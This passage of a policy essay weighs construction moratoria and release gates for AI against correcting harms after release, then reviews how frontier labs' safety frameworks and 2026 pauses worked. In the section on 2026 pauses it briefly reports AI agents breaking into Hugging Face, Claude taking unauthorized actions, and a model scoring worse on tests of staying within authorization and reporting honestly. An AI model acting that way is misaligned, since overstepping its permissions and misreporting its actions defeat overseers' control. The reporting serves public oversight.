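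Neither bill had left committee by late August, when LegiScan listed 15 House sponsors, all Democrats. Both expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The bills' prospects may then improve somewhat, because Democrats will control both chambers. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democratic leaders have joined calls for an AI bill but that the White House could be unreceptive. Supporting an AI bill doesn't mean supporting a halt to construction, however. Construction halts have gone further locally, where Sanders' office counted more than 100 communities with data center moratoria by March 2026.

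### Other proposals and what would answer them

A 2025 statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks, has a shorter condition for lifting a ban. Its signers, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and there is "strong public buy-in." S. 4214 quotes the statement in its findings. Because the ban covers development, it would apply before there was a model to test.

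Both conditions have to hold for the ban to end. It would stay if 95% of researchers came to believe that superintelligence was controllable but most of the public still opposed it, or if the public accepted it while researchers remained divided. Scientific consensus depends at least partly on evidence, and a survey of researchers could measure it once someone had decided whom to survey and what share was enough. Public buy-in requires consent. A referendum, an act of a legislature or a run of opinion polls might each count as consent, but their results could differ. The passage that the bill quotes sets no figure for either condition and doesn't specify who decides whether it has been met.

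The public might also agree to superintelligence without learning anything about its effect on jobs. People often consent to things whose consequences they can't predict, and they have the right to do so under the argument from legitimacy. A supporter who wants the jobs question answered first would need to add that as a condition.

The 2019 annual report of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social effects, called for governments and businesses to stop using facial recognition in sensitive social and political settings until the risks were fully studied and adequate regulations were in place. Legislators can supply regulations, although people will disagree about whether they are adequate. The requirement that risks be "fully studied" is harder to meet, because researchers nearly always find something more to study. A workable version would name the required studies and set a deadline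 for finishing them.

On November 12, 2026, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. The nonprofits want to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

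If the plaintiffs won such an order, whatever persuaded the court to lift it would count as an answer, such as evidence of safety, a new statute or a settlement. A lawsuit appeals to people who have lost patience with legislators because it doesn't need a majority in Congress. It fits the argument from legitimacy less well, because the decision would move from company executives to a judge, who has to apply the law on business practices and has no mandate to decide how much automation the public wants. The warnings the plaintiffs cite concern a threat to humanity, so the reasons for the suit are closer to those for a capability gate than the reasons for S. 4214 are, even though the suit asks for a much broader halt.

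### Amodei's remarks on jobs

In early December 2026, two short news reports attributed to Amodei a view that goes beyond his November plan. *Anthropic CEO：出于就业风险考虑，AI的部署可能需要放缓* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 格隆汇 (Gelonghui), reports that he said AI deployment may need to slow because of risks to employment. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* (2026) reports that he said these risks may constrain the speed of deployment in the United States.

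If Amodei said deployment *may need* to slow, he is recommending caution, or at least considering it. If he said job risks *may constrain* deployment, he could simply be predicting that worried voters or employers will obstruct it. Neither outlet quotes his words on jobs or identifies where he said them. Both reports appeared on December 7 and pair the remark with his opposition to a pause by the United States alone, so the source is probably the post on X in which he discussed a pause late on December 6.

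AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026), a Reuters story about that post, doesn't mention jobs. It reports that Amodei would support a pause only if it were global and included China. He called the chances of that "very low" but thought it worth trying, and believed such a pause could give researchers at least another year or two to make progress on safety and alignment. He considered a global slowdown more realistic, with democracies constraining China through security measures and export controls, and China limiting its own AI because of the threat to the Communist Party's rule.

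So Amodei may now accept harm to workers as a reason to slow down, whereas his plan for a law addressed that harm through measurement and wage insurance. This would be a real concession to the other side. But none of the three reports describes a gate for jobs, with a finding that would close it and a condition that would reopen it. Slower deployment could mean a company choosing to introduce a product over 18 months instead of six, without anyone having answered a question first.

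### Whether holding back buildings answers a question about jobs

Only one of the three harms Ocasio-Cortez cites, the effect on electric bills, depends directly on new data centers, which would draw more power. Even if none were built, immigration agents, makers of deepfakes, and employers who want to replace clerks could keep using existing AI systems.

A halt would affect jobs mainly by making computing power scarcer and more expensive. Suppose a clerk costs an employer $50,000 a year and an AI system that does the same work uses $2,000 of computing. If the halt tripled the price of computing, the system would cost $6,000, and the employer would still save $44,000. The price would have to rise 25-fold to remove the saving. A student who pays $240 a year for a chatbot might give it up if the price tripled to $720. Scarcity would tend to push out the uses people will pay least for, which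 don't usually include replacing paid workers.

The halt would do more to delay job losses that depend on future models. If the next generation needs data centers that don't exist yet, the halt would give some extra time to workers whom only that generation could replace. The length of the delay would depend on how much developers could improve their models with existing computing power.

Extra time doesn't by itself produce an answer. S. 4214 would require quarterly public reports on each data center's finances, water, energy, emissions, noise and wages. The reports would have to count the temporary and permanent jobs created at the data center, but not the jobs lost in offices that use its models. After five years of these reports, Congress could know a great deal about data centers' electricity use but almost nothing about AI's effect on clerical jobs. Economists such as McCrory would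 keep studying employment during a moratorium, but they can do that without one.

The bill would also let communities affected by a data center vote to approve or reject it. That makes sense for noise, water and electric bills, but these are the wrong voters for broader questions about society. A town might welcome the tax revenue and construction work, while the clerks whom the models displace live in other states and have no say.

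Buildings are therefore linked to jobs mostly because halting construction puts pressure on companies. An inspector can find a 20-megawatt construction site, whereas a company can release a model in minutes, and each month of delay costs the owner money. A strike applies similar pressure, since it doesn't raise wages until the employer agrees to pay more. But a strike ends when the two sides reach a deal, and the companies that lose money under S. 4214 can't end the moratorium by making one. Even if they offered to retrain clerks or share their profits, they would still have to wait for Congress.

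## The case for acting after release, and when waiting is worth its cost

The alternative to a gate is to let companies release AI systems and then correct whatever goes wrong. People who favor this think regulators know too little to decide in advance, because many effects appear only once people use a system. They add that delaying a release also harms people.

The point about knowledge comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the facts a planner needs are spread across millions of people and that no authority can collect them all. Amodei mentions it as a reason regulation is often ineffective and burdensome. The argument is strongest against gates tied to societal questions. To predict what an AI system will do to clerical jobs, a minister would have to know how thousands of employers will use it, and most of them haven't decided yet.

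*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) distinguishes two ways of discovering harm. With "lab learning," researchers can discover it before release, as in a drug trial. With learning by doing, harm shows up only in use, and wider use reveals it sooner. Gans thinks lab learning works poorly when a system's effects depend on how people respond to it. A short trial in schools might show that chatbots make students' work harder to assess and reduce their motivation, but miss the new ways of learning that develop later.

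A simple version of Gans' model shows how learning by doing can justify releasing a system that is expected to lose money in its first year. Suppose a system would bring $10 million a year if it is safe and cost society $20 million a year if it is harmful, and the chance that it is harmful is 40%. In its first year it loses $2 million on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20). But if a year of full use shows whether the system is safe, the regulator can keep a safe one and withdraw a harmful one, so the second year brings an average of $6 million. Release then gains an average of $4 million over two years, whereas it would lose an average of $4 million if nobody could withdraw the system.

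The result also depends on the assumption that harm shows up only in use. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) instead assume that society learns about the risks as time passes, and they conclude that adoption should be gradual.

Critics of the FDA have long pointed to patients who died waiting for a drug to be approved. Delaying AI could also hurt some of the workers a gate is meant to protect. Gans cites several studies in which AI raised productivity, especially among less skilled or less experienced workers. A gate on office AI would keep it from new clerks it could help, although a clerk who becomes more productive won't necessarily keep the job.

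### Collingridge's dilemma

Both sides of this debate cite David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, he argued that people can easily control a new technology but don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. The other half of the problem, as quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, is that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow."

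Opponents of gates argue that a rule written in ignorance will probably be a bad one. Supporters argue that waiting makes changes harder to reverse, because an insurer that has already laid off its clerks, for example, will fight any attempt to undo the change. Amodei uses this dilemma to explain why Anthropic only recently came to support binding rules.

Collingridge's own solution was for societies to keep several options open, move in small steps, and prefer technologies whose mistakes are quick to find and cheap to fix. He distrusted projects that take a long time to build, come in large units, need a lot of capital and depend on specialized infrastructure, such as nuclear power and the space shuttle. A large data center fits much of that description and a chatbot on a company's own servers does not, so his advice may favor more caution about data centers than about the software.

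Experience since 1980 suggests that late control is often possible. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, notes that industrial countries had millions of polluting cars on the road before they started cleaning them up. It also cites estimates that deaths from US coal-fired power fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010 as controls tightened. Acting after release worked in that case, but too late for the people who had already died. The article attributes most such successes to risks with well-understood causes, such as known pollutants. It finds control harder when the harm depends on how people respond to a technology, or when the technology is diffuse and hard to define, and both are true of AI's effect on jobs.

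### Tools for use after release

Liability makes a company pay for harm its product has caused, which gives it a reason to be careful beforehand. But liability can also discourage useful products. Gans cites a finding that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. Liability also does little for a clerk who loses a job to AI, because an employer can generally replace staff with software without breaking any law.

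Regulators learn what has gone wrong from incident reports, which Amodei wants to be prompt and mandatory for his four catastrophic risks. They can then order a company to withdraw the model. Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5 showed that a company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded.

Other tools compensate workers or slow the loss of jobs. When displaced workers take lower-paying jobs, wage insurance covers some or all of the difference for a limited time. A clerk whose pay falls from $50,000 a year to $36,000 would get up to $14,000 a year. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) cites US evidence that wage insurance raises employment enough to pay for itself, but says studies from Canada and Germany are less encouraging.

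Retention incentives are tax credits for companies that move workers into new roles instead of laying them off. They can preserve jobs in a downturn, but Anthropic warns they can also prop up unproductive firms and attract fraud. A cheaper step might be to remove a bias in the tax code. Anthropic's collection of policy responses includes a proposal by Revana Sharfuddin of the Mercatus Center, who notes that US businesses can deduct the cost of an AI system immediately but face many restrictions on deducting the cost of training workers.

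Taxes can pay for all this. Amodei suggests taxing the relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax if AI permanently reduces the demand for labor.

Some proposals would make the help automatic. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* includes cash, training and wage insurance that expand when disruption from AI passes set thresholds. Anthropic's framework uses the overall unemployment rate, with different responses at about 5%, about 10% and unprecedented levels. The overall rate is easier to measure because nobody has to work out which job losses AI caused, but an ordinary recession could also trigger them.

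At about 10% unemployment, Anthropic would also support regulations to manage how quickly AI displaces workers, provided they applied to every firm. So six months before Amodei's reported remarks in December, the company had already accepted job loss as a possible reason for slowing AI. Unlike the clerical-jobs gate, this approach would let AI systems go ahead by default until unemployment reached the trigger.

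Automatic triggers can be late. Since 1970, the United States has had one that extends unemployment benefits when a state's unemployment is high. Anthropic says this trigger can respond late and unevenly, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. The Centre for Future Generations' *Preparing for AI labour shocks should be a resilience priority for Europe* warns that national statistics lag behind changes inside companies, so governments that wait for the statistics may miss their chance to prepare.

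### The value of waiting

The standard economic argument for waiting comes from two papers about the environment. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studies development that permanently destroys a natural area. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) uses the example of a ring road through public forests around Paris. If planners wait, they can still build the road after learning that the forest is worth little, but once they cut it down, they can't act on anything they learn about its value. Planners who compare only today's average estimates overlook this advantage of waiting and choose the irreversible option too often.

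Quasi-option value, economists' term for the value of what planners learn by waiting, doesn't always justify delay. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote Arrow and Fisher's statement that an irreversible action can still be worth taking, because irreversibility only reduces the benefits that planners weigh against the costs. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* adds that delay gains nothing if the uncertainty will never be resolved.

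A small model applies this reasoning to an AI system. It has six quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the system is harmful.
- *L* is the size of the harm.
- *r* is the share of the harm that people can undo after release.
- *d* is the benefit lost in each year of waiting.
- *T* is the number of years waited.
- *q* is the chance that waiting yields the answer.

Waiting helps if the system is harmful and the wait reveals this. Society then avoids the part of the harm it could not have undone, which is *L*(1 − *r*). If the system is safe, waiting costs society *d* for each year. So:

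gain from waiting = *q* · *p* · *L* · (1 − *r*) − (1 − *p*) · *d* · *T*

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 0.1, *L* is $200 billion and *d* is $10 billion. Suppose also that a one-year wait (*T* = 1) is certain to yield the answer (*q* = 1) and that nobody can undo any of the harm (*r* = 0). Waiting then avoids an expected $20 billion in harm and costs an expected $9 billion in benefits, for a gain of $11 billion. The gain falls to zero if *q* is 0.45 or if the wait lasts about 2.2 years. If people can undo half the harm after release, the gain shrinks to $1 billion.

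The model assumes that release is still the right choice if no answer comes. With these numbers, that is true if a safe system would keep bringing benefits for more than about 2.2 years. If release were the wrong choice without an answer, waiting would instead be valuable for the chance to learn that the system is safe.

The formula also weights a dollar of harm and a dollar of benefit equally, ignores interest, and assumes that an inconclusive study leaves *p* unchanged. It also assumes that the gate prevents the harm, so the gain would be smaller if a rival's similar system caused some of the same harm. But the formula leaves out any benefit of waiting other than learning. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) notes that a slower pace also allows time to write laws and develop defenses.

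### What the two sides disagree about

With the same *p*, *L* and *d*, the longest justified wait is about 2.2 × *q* × (1 − *r*) years. People who agree on the danger can therefore disagree about whether to wait, as these invented cases show.

| Case | *q* | *r* | *T* | Longest wait worth its cost | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A weapons test, as a supporter of capability gates might see it | 0.8 | 0 | 2 months | 1.8 years | 14.5 |
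| A study of jobs, as a supporter of societal gates might see it | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1 year | 1.6 years | 5.4 |
| A study of jobs, as an opponent might see it | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2 years | Under 3 months | −16 |

Evidence can narrow these disagreements. Past studies show how often they settled the question (*q*) and how long they took (*T*), and past technologies show how much harm governments managed to repair (*r*). Evidence on *p* and *L* is harder to find for a system unlike any before it, and they can matter just as much. If *L* were ten times as large, even the opponent's assumptions would slightly favor waiting. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which the value of waiting to learn mattered considerably less than valuing the forest correctly.

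Some supporters of societal gates would reject the whole calculation. If the public has a right to decide, the purpose of waiting is to get its consent, and consent has no value in that calculation.

Under the model, a good outcome also doesn't show that an earlier decision was right. Koh and Sanguanmoo judge that the 2023 call to pause giant AI experiments now looks premature, since more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and have taught people a great deal. That is some evidence that the chance of harm, *p*, was low and that people learn from using the systems. But even if *p* had been 10%, there would have been a 90% chance that nothing went wrong.

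### Releasing a little at a time

A regulator can also allow a limited release, which helps when harm shows up only in use. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil companies, which drill exploratory wells to find out whether an offshore field is worth developing. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies the same idea to businesses adopting AI. A pilot lets a firm learn how well a system works in its own organization without the cost of full deployment.

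Assume the original numbers, with irreversible harm and a one-year wait, but only a 20% chance that waiting yields the answer if no one uses the system. Waiting is then worse than full release by 5. If releasing the system to 10% of users for the year raises the chance to 80%, the limited release avoids an expected 14.4 in harm and gives up 8.1 in benefits, so it is better than full release by 6.3.

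This assumes that harm grows in proportion to use. That may be roughly true of lost clerical jobs, but a single user could start an epidemic. A pilot can also miss effects that appear only at scale. An insurer that tries a system in one office can learn how many clerks it would still need, but not what happens to the rest when every insurer adopts the system.

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose a more flexible version, in which regulators cap how fast a technology can grow and adjust the cap as they learn. They prove that, in their model, this policy gives society the best guaranteed result even if the regulator doesn't know what the company knows or how much it stands to gain. It is also the only such policy that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. The proof doesn't determine where to set the cap or how to enforce it, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave both questions to democratic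 debate.

### Why less harm may be reversible than it seems

Supporters of gates reply that *r* is smaller than it looks, because people may not repair harm even when they can. Suppose a compensation program could undo 60% of the harm, with *q* = 1 and *T* = 1. If the program were certain to pass, waiting would lose 1, so release would be slightly better. But if Congress had only a 50% chance of passing it, the expected *r* would be 0.3, and waiting would gain 5.

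Entrenched interests, such as the insurer that let its clerks go, lower that chance. Genus and Stirling describe two more obstacles that Collingridge identified. Competitors focus on improving the dominant technology and stop exploring alternatives, and experts committed to it avoid criticism. The clean-up of cars and coal plants shows that governments can overcome such resistance, but harm continues while they try.

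Lost trust is another harm that money may not repair. Genus and Stirling cite a 2000 report in which the British House of Lords recognized that citizens distrusted official science after several controversies over technology. People who feel misled about one AI system may reject the next one even if it is safe, or refuse to believe the regulator who approves it. Amodei already sees hostility to data centers as largely an outlet for wider economic anxiety about AI.

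Even programs that reach workers may make up only a little of what they lost. Anthropic's *Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs* combines 56 randomized US studies. On average, offering someone a training place raised their earnings by roughly $1,000 a year, at a cost of about $13,000. That would replace about 7% of the $14,000 a year lost by the clerk in the earlier example. Wage insurance could replace much more, but only while the payments lasted.

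Opponents of gates therefore have a practical reason to support wage insurance and automatic benefits now. A program already in place when layoffs come raises *r* more reliably than a promise to pass one afterward, and so weakens the case for waiting.

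## Whether companies' capability thresholds have held back releases

AI developers have applied capability gates to their own models since 2023, so there is some evidence of how such gates work in practice. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies that match safeguards to model capabilities. Anthropic's policy is the easiest to track because the company posts every version and describes what changed.

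### From evaluation to sign-off

Until February 2026, Anthropic staff evaluated new models, for example by asking them questions that someone trying to make a pathogen would need answered, and compared the results with the policy's capability thresholds. If a model had crossed one, Anthropic had to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Finally, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the model had crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards were good enough.

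ASL-3 was mainly for models that could help people with modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. It required classifiers, separate AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. It also required stronger protection against theft of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

Crossing a threshold didn't by itself stop a release. Anthropic had to pause only if a model was ready before its safeguards were. A company that prepares well may never have to delay anything, so a framework that has caused no delays may still have changed what the company released.

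In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. The company hadn't established that the model had crossed the threshold for biological weapons, but it could no longer rule this out, so it acted as if the model had. In its announcement of version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) says the ASL-3 requirement led it to develop increasingly accurate classifiers, and that some other companies now use similar ones.

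### Tests that didn't settle the question

The policy proved hard to follow exactly. Anthropic's log of changes lists four lapses in the first year. Staff finished one round of evaluations three days late, and they replaced some tests of autonomy without updating the policy. Some evaluations left out basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best. In one domain, the tests weren't designed to show that a model had the required safety margin. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six so that staff wouldn't rush.

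A bigger problem was that the results became less clear as the models improved. By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly and easily. The company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing these tests didn't show that it was high. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity." The company supported an extensive trial in a wet lab, where people do real biological work, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

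This should discourage anyone who expects a weapons test to give a clear answer within a couple of months. It also weakens the contrast between gates tied to dangerous capabilities and gates tied to societal questions. A biology study that takes longer than the time between one model and the next has much the same problem as a study of clerical jobs.

Anthropic had similar trouble testing whether AI could do AI research. On February 10, 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. But it said that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like."

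### The end of the commitment to pause

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the commitment to pause. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company kept its ASL-3 safeguards among its own commitments and moved stricter protection against theft by governments to its recommendations for the industry.

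Anthropic gave several reasons. Ambiguous tests made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act, and the US government had turned toward competitiveness and economic growth. One company might also be unable to put in place the safeguards for more capable models, since the research organization RAND describes its highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible." Anthropic also argued that if it paused while its rivals continued, less responsible developers could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research.

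*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, likewise refers to "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone. But Anthropic also had a commercial interest in concluding that it shouldn't have to pause.

The old commitment was weaker than many people thought. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund point to an escape clause in a footnote. The original version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency." The second version let it do so if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

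The commitment also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could require very expensive safeguards or a pause. This incentive is more dangerous when the tests are ambiguous, because managers can more easily find support for the answer they want. Williams and Freund eventually concluded that admitting the constraints was better than leaving in place a promise Anthropic wouldn't honor. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

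In place of the commitment, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which assesses the overall risk from its models and explains why it is proceeding. It also publishes a list of nonbinding safety goals. The new arrangement is closer to a disclosure duty than to a gate, because Anthropic could report that the risk across the industry was unacceptably high and still release a model.

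Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May 2026. Version 3.1 clarified that the company could still pause whenever it thought appropriate. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to help oversee the company, request outside reviews of Risk Reports. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

### What developers held back in 2026

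| When | What the developer held back | Reason | Did a preset capability threshold decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations | Its skill at finding flaws in software | No |
| July | OpenAI paused model training | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face | No |
| August | OpenAI halted some internal work on Astra | It couldn't rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities | Yes |
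| About September 1 | Anthropic disclosed a pause in some training | Claude had taken unauthorized actions | No |
| September | OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results on alignment tests | No |
| November | Anthropic delayed training its next model | It wanted better security and alignment | No |
| November | Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models | It wanted better systems for flagging harmful use | No |

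Anthropic made all of its decisions in the table after dropping its commitment to pause. Its policy could hardly have required the restriction on Mythos Preview, because version 3.0 had removed all references to cyber operations, which earlier versions had listed only as a capability under assessment. Management decided to limit access, and Anterola and colleagues' estimates support that decision. They estimated that restricting a model like this one to vetted customers removed nearly all the added harm.

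The clearest case of a threshold constraining a model is OpenAI's response to Astra in August. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on difficult targets when given only a general goal. According to *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026), the company said it "cannot rule out" such capabilities in Astra. It restricted the model's access to networks and tools, monitored every run in which the model acted as an agent, and halted any work on Astra that didn't meet the new controls.

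OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*). The threshold therefore changed how OpenAI handled the model for at least a few weeks, but if it delayed the release at all, the delay was short.

Accidents prompted two of the other pauses, at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, report that Anthropic had earlier said it wouldn't need to pause if its guardrails were followed.

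GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, according to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One tested whether the model stayed within what it was authorized to do, and the other tested whether it reported its actions honestly. Both evaluations measure how a model behaves, while a capability threshold concerns what it is able to do.

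If the rule was that a model must not be worse than the last one, OpenAI may not have applied it consistently. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) cites a British government study in which GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations at a higher rate than OpenAI's previous models. However, the study came out after GPT-6 Astra's release and used different tests. OpenAI planned to build later versions on the same base model as GPT-6.1, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

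Anthropic's training delay was not based on a published test. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security" and was not responding to an incident. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (CyberScoop, 2026) reports that the delay runs from November to January and that Amodei could extend it if he is "not satisfied" with progress by then. Anthropic therefore chose the standard and will judge whether it has met it.

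Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. They think their model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate also doesn't include the benefit of using the six weeks to protect Anthropic's weights, one of the main purposes of the delay.

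Outsiders find it hard to check even that much. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. The evaluators Anthropic has begun to embed in the company might be able to tell.

Anthropic's pause covers the general release of new advanced models, Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It will last until Anthropic has developed better internal systems for flagging harmful use, according to Crossmap News' *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026). This more definite condition makes the pause a real deployment gate, although Anthropic alone decides when the systems are good enough.

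So managers' judgment decided six of the seven cases. That judgment may have been good, and it caught problems that no threshold covered, but nobody outside the companies could have predicted the decisions from the published rules. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, made this complaint to Fortune (2026) in September, calling for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down."

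### How the frameworks scored

Most frameworks are vaguely worded, which helps explain why they are poor predictors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and up to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Writing "we may consider" scored lower than writing "we will."

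Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. A company that copied its peers' best provision on each criterion would have scored 54%, so higher scores were possible with provisions companies had already written. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, which should determine where it sets its thresholds. Most also kept discretion over major steps such as pausing development.

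These scores measure what companies wrote, so a company could score well with a threshold set too high for any model to reach. They also predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. The researchers work for SaferAI, a nonprofit that helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third. They disclose this and publish their reasons for every score.

### Persuasion, a societal risk that OpenAI stopped tracking

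One company, OpenAI, did try to include a societal risk in its gate. Its original Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion, meaning a model's ability to change what people believe or do, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and autonomy. In February 2025, OpenAI released its deep research model in ChatGPT but held it back from the service that lets other developers build on its models while it reconsidered how to assess the risk of persuasion.

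OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. It said it would address the risk through its guidelines for model behavior, its ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations. Except for the guidelines, these measures apply to users once a model is available. OpenAI offered deep research to outside developers that June, but the timing alone doesn't show that the framework change was the reason.

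OpenAI's revised framework tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable and severe, go beyond what people could already do, and are instantaneous or irremediable. Stelling and colleagues note that OpenAI doesn't explain why the categories it excludes fail these criteria. Persuasion is measurable enough that Google DeepMind still tracks harmful manipulation. The last criterion is probably harder for persuasion to meet, because persuasion tends to change a society gradually and people may be able to counter it. The same would apply to clerical job losses, so a framework with these criteria will tend to leave out societal questions however large the harm.

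### What the law makes binding

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. The law sets no capability threshold and doesn't let the state block a release. A developer that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what would count as a violation. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November. That is about 80,000 times the maximum fine for one violation.

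A company also has a reason to promise less if its promises will be enforced. Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations, and Stelling and colleagues consider it less comprehensive than the voluntary policy they scored.

New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish frameworks and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law close to California's.

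The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a gate. It imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and companies can show compliance by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office and agree to proceed with a model only if its risks are acceptable. They define "acceptable" themselves, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to restrict or recall a model and fine its developer. The code also requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation, so OpenAI, which signed it, still has to consider in Europe a risk close to the one it removed from its own framework.

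### Rules written by the companies they bind

Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture treats the industry and its regulator as separate, but a company with a voluntary framework regulates itself. Its earlier promises can still serve as a benchmark, and several companies have changed theirs at convenient times:

- In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to stop. It activated ASL-3 eight days later.
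- xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025. Stelling and colleagues report that the model's cyber capabilities exceeded the thresholds in xAI's draft framework. The final framework, published in August, had no such thresholds.
- In February 2026, two weeks after Anthropic had described the difficulty of ruling out its lower threshold for AI research, it dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one.
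- OpenAI was rewriting its framework by mid-August 2026, less than two weeks after it had said that Astra might be "Critical," as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports.

The case against xAI is the strongest, because the company had released a model that exceeded the thresholds it then removed. The other cases have plausible innocent explanations. Anthropic called its change on insiders minor, and it published the sabotage risk report that crossing the lower research threshold would have required. OpenAI was adding monitoring that increased its computing costs by about 20%, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted to make compliance cheaper. None of these cases proves intent, which Carpenter and Moss require.

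Holding back a release can hurt or help a company commercially. Jackson notes that some users responded to the cancellation of GPT-6.1 by promising to switch to Anthropic. But *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news of its November delay. If investors reward caution, a pause costs a company less, but it is weaker evidence that the company is willing to make sacrifices for safety.

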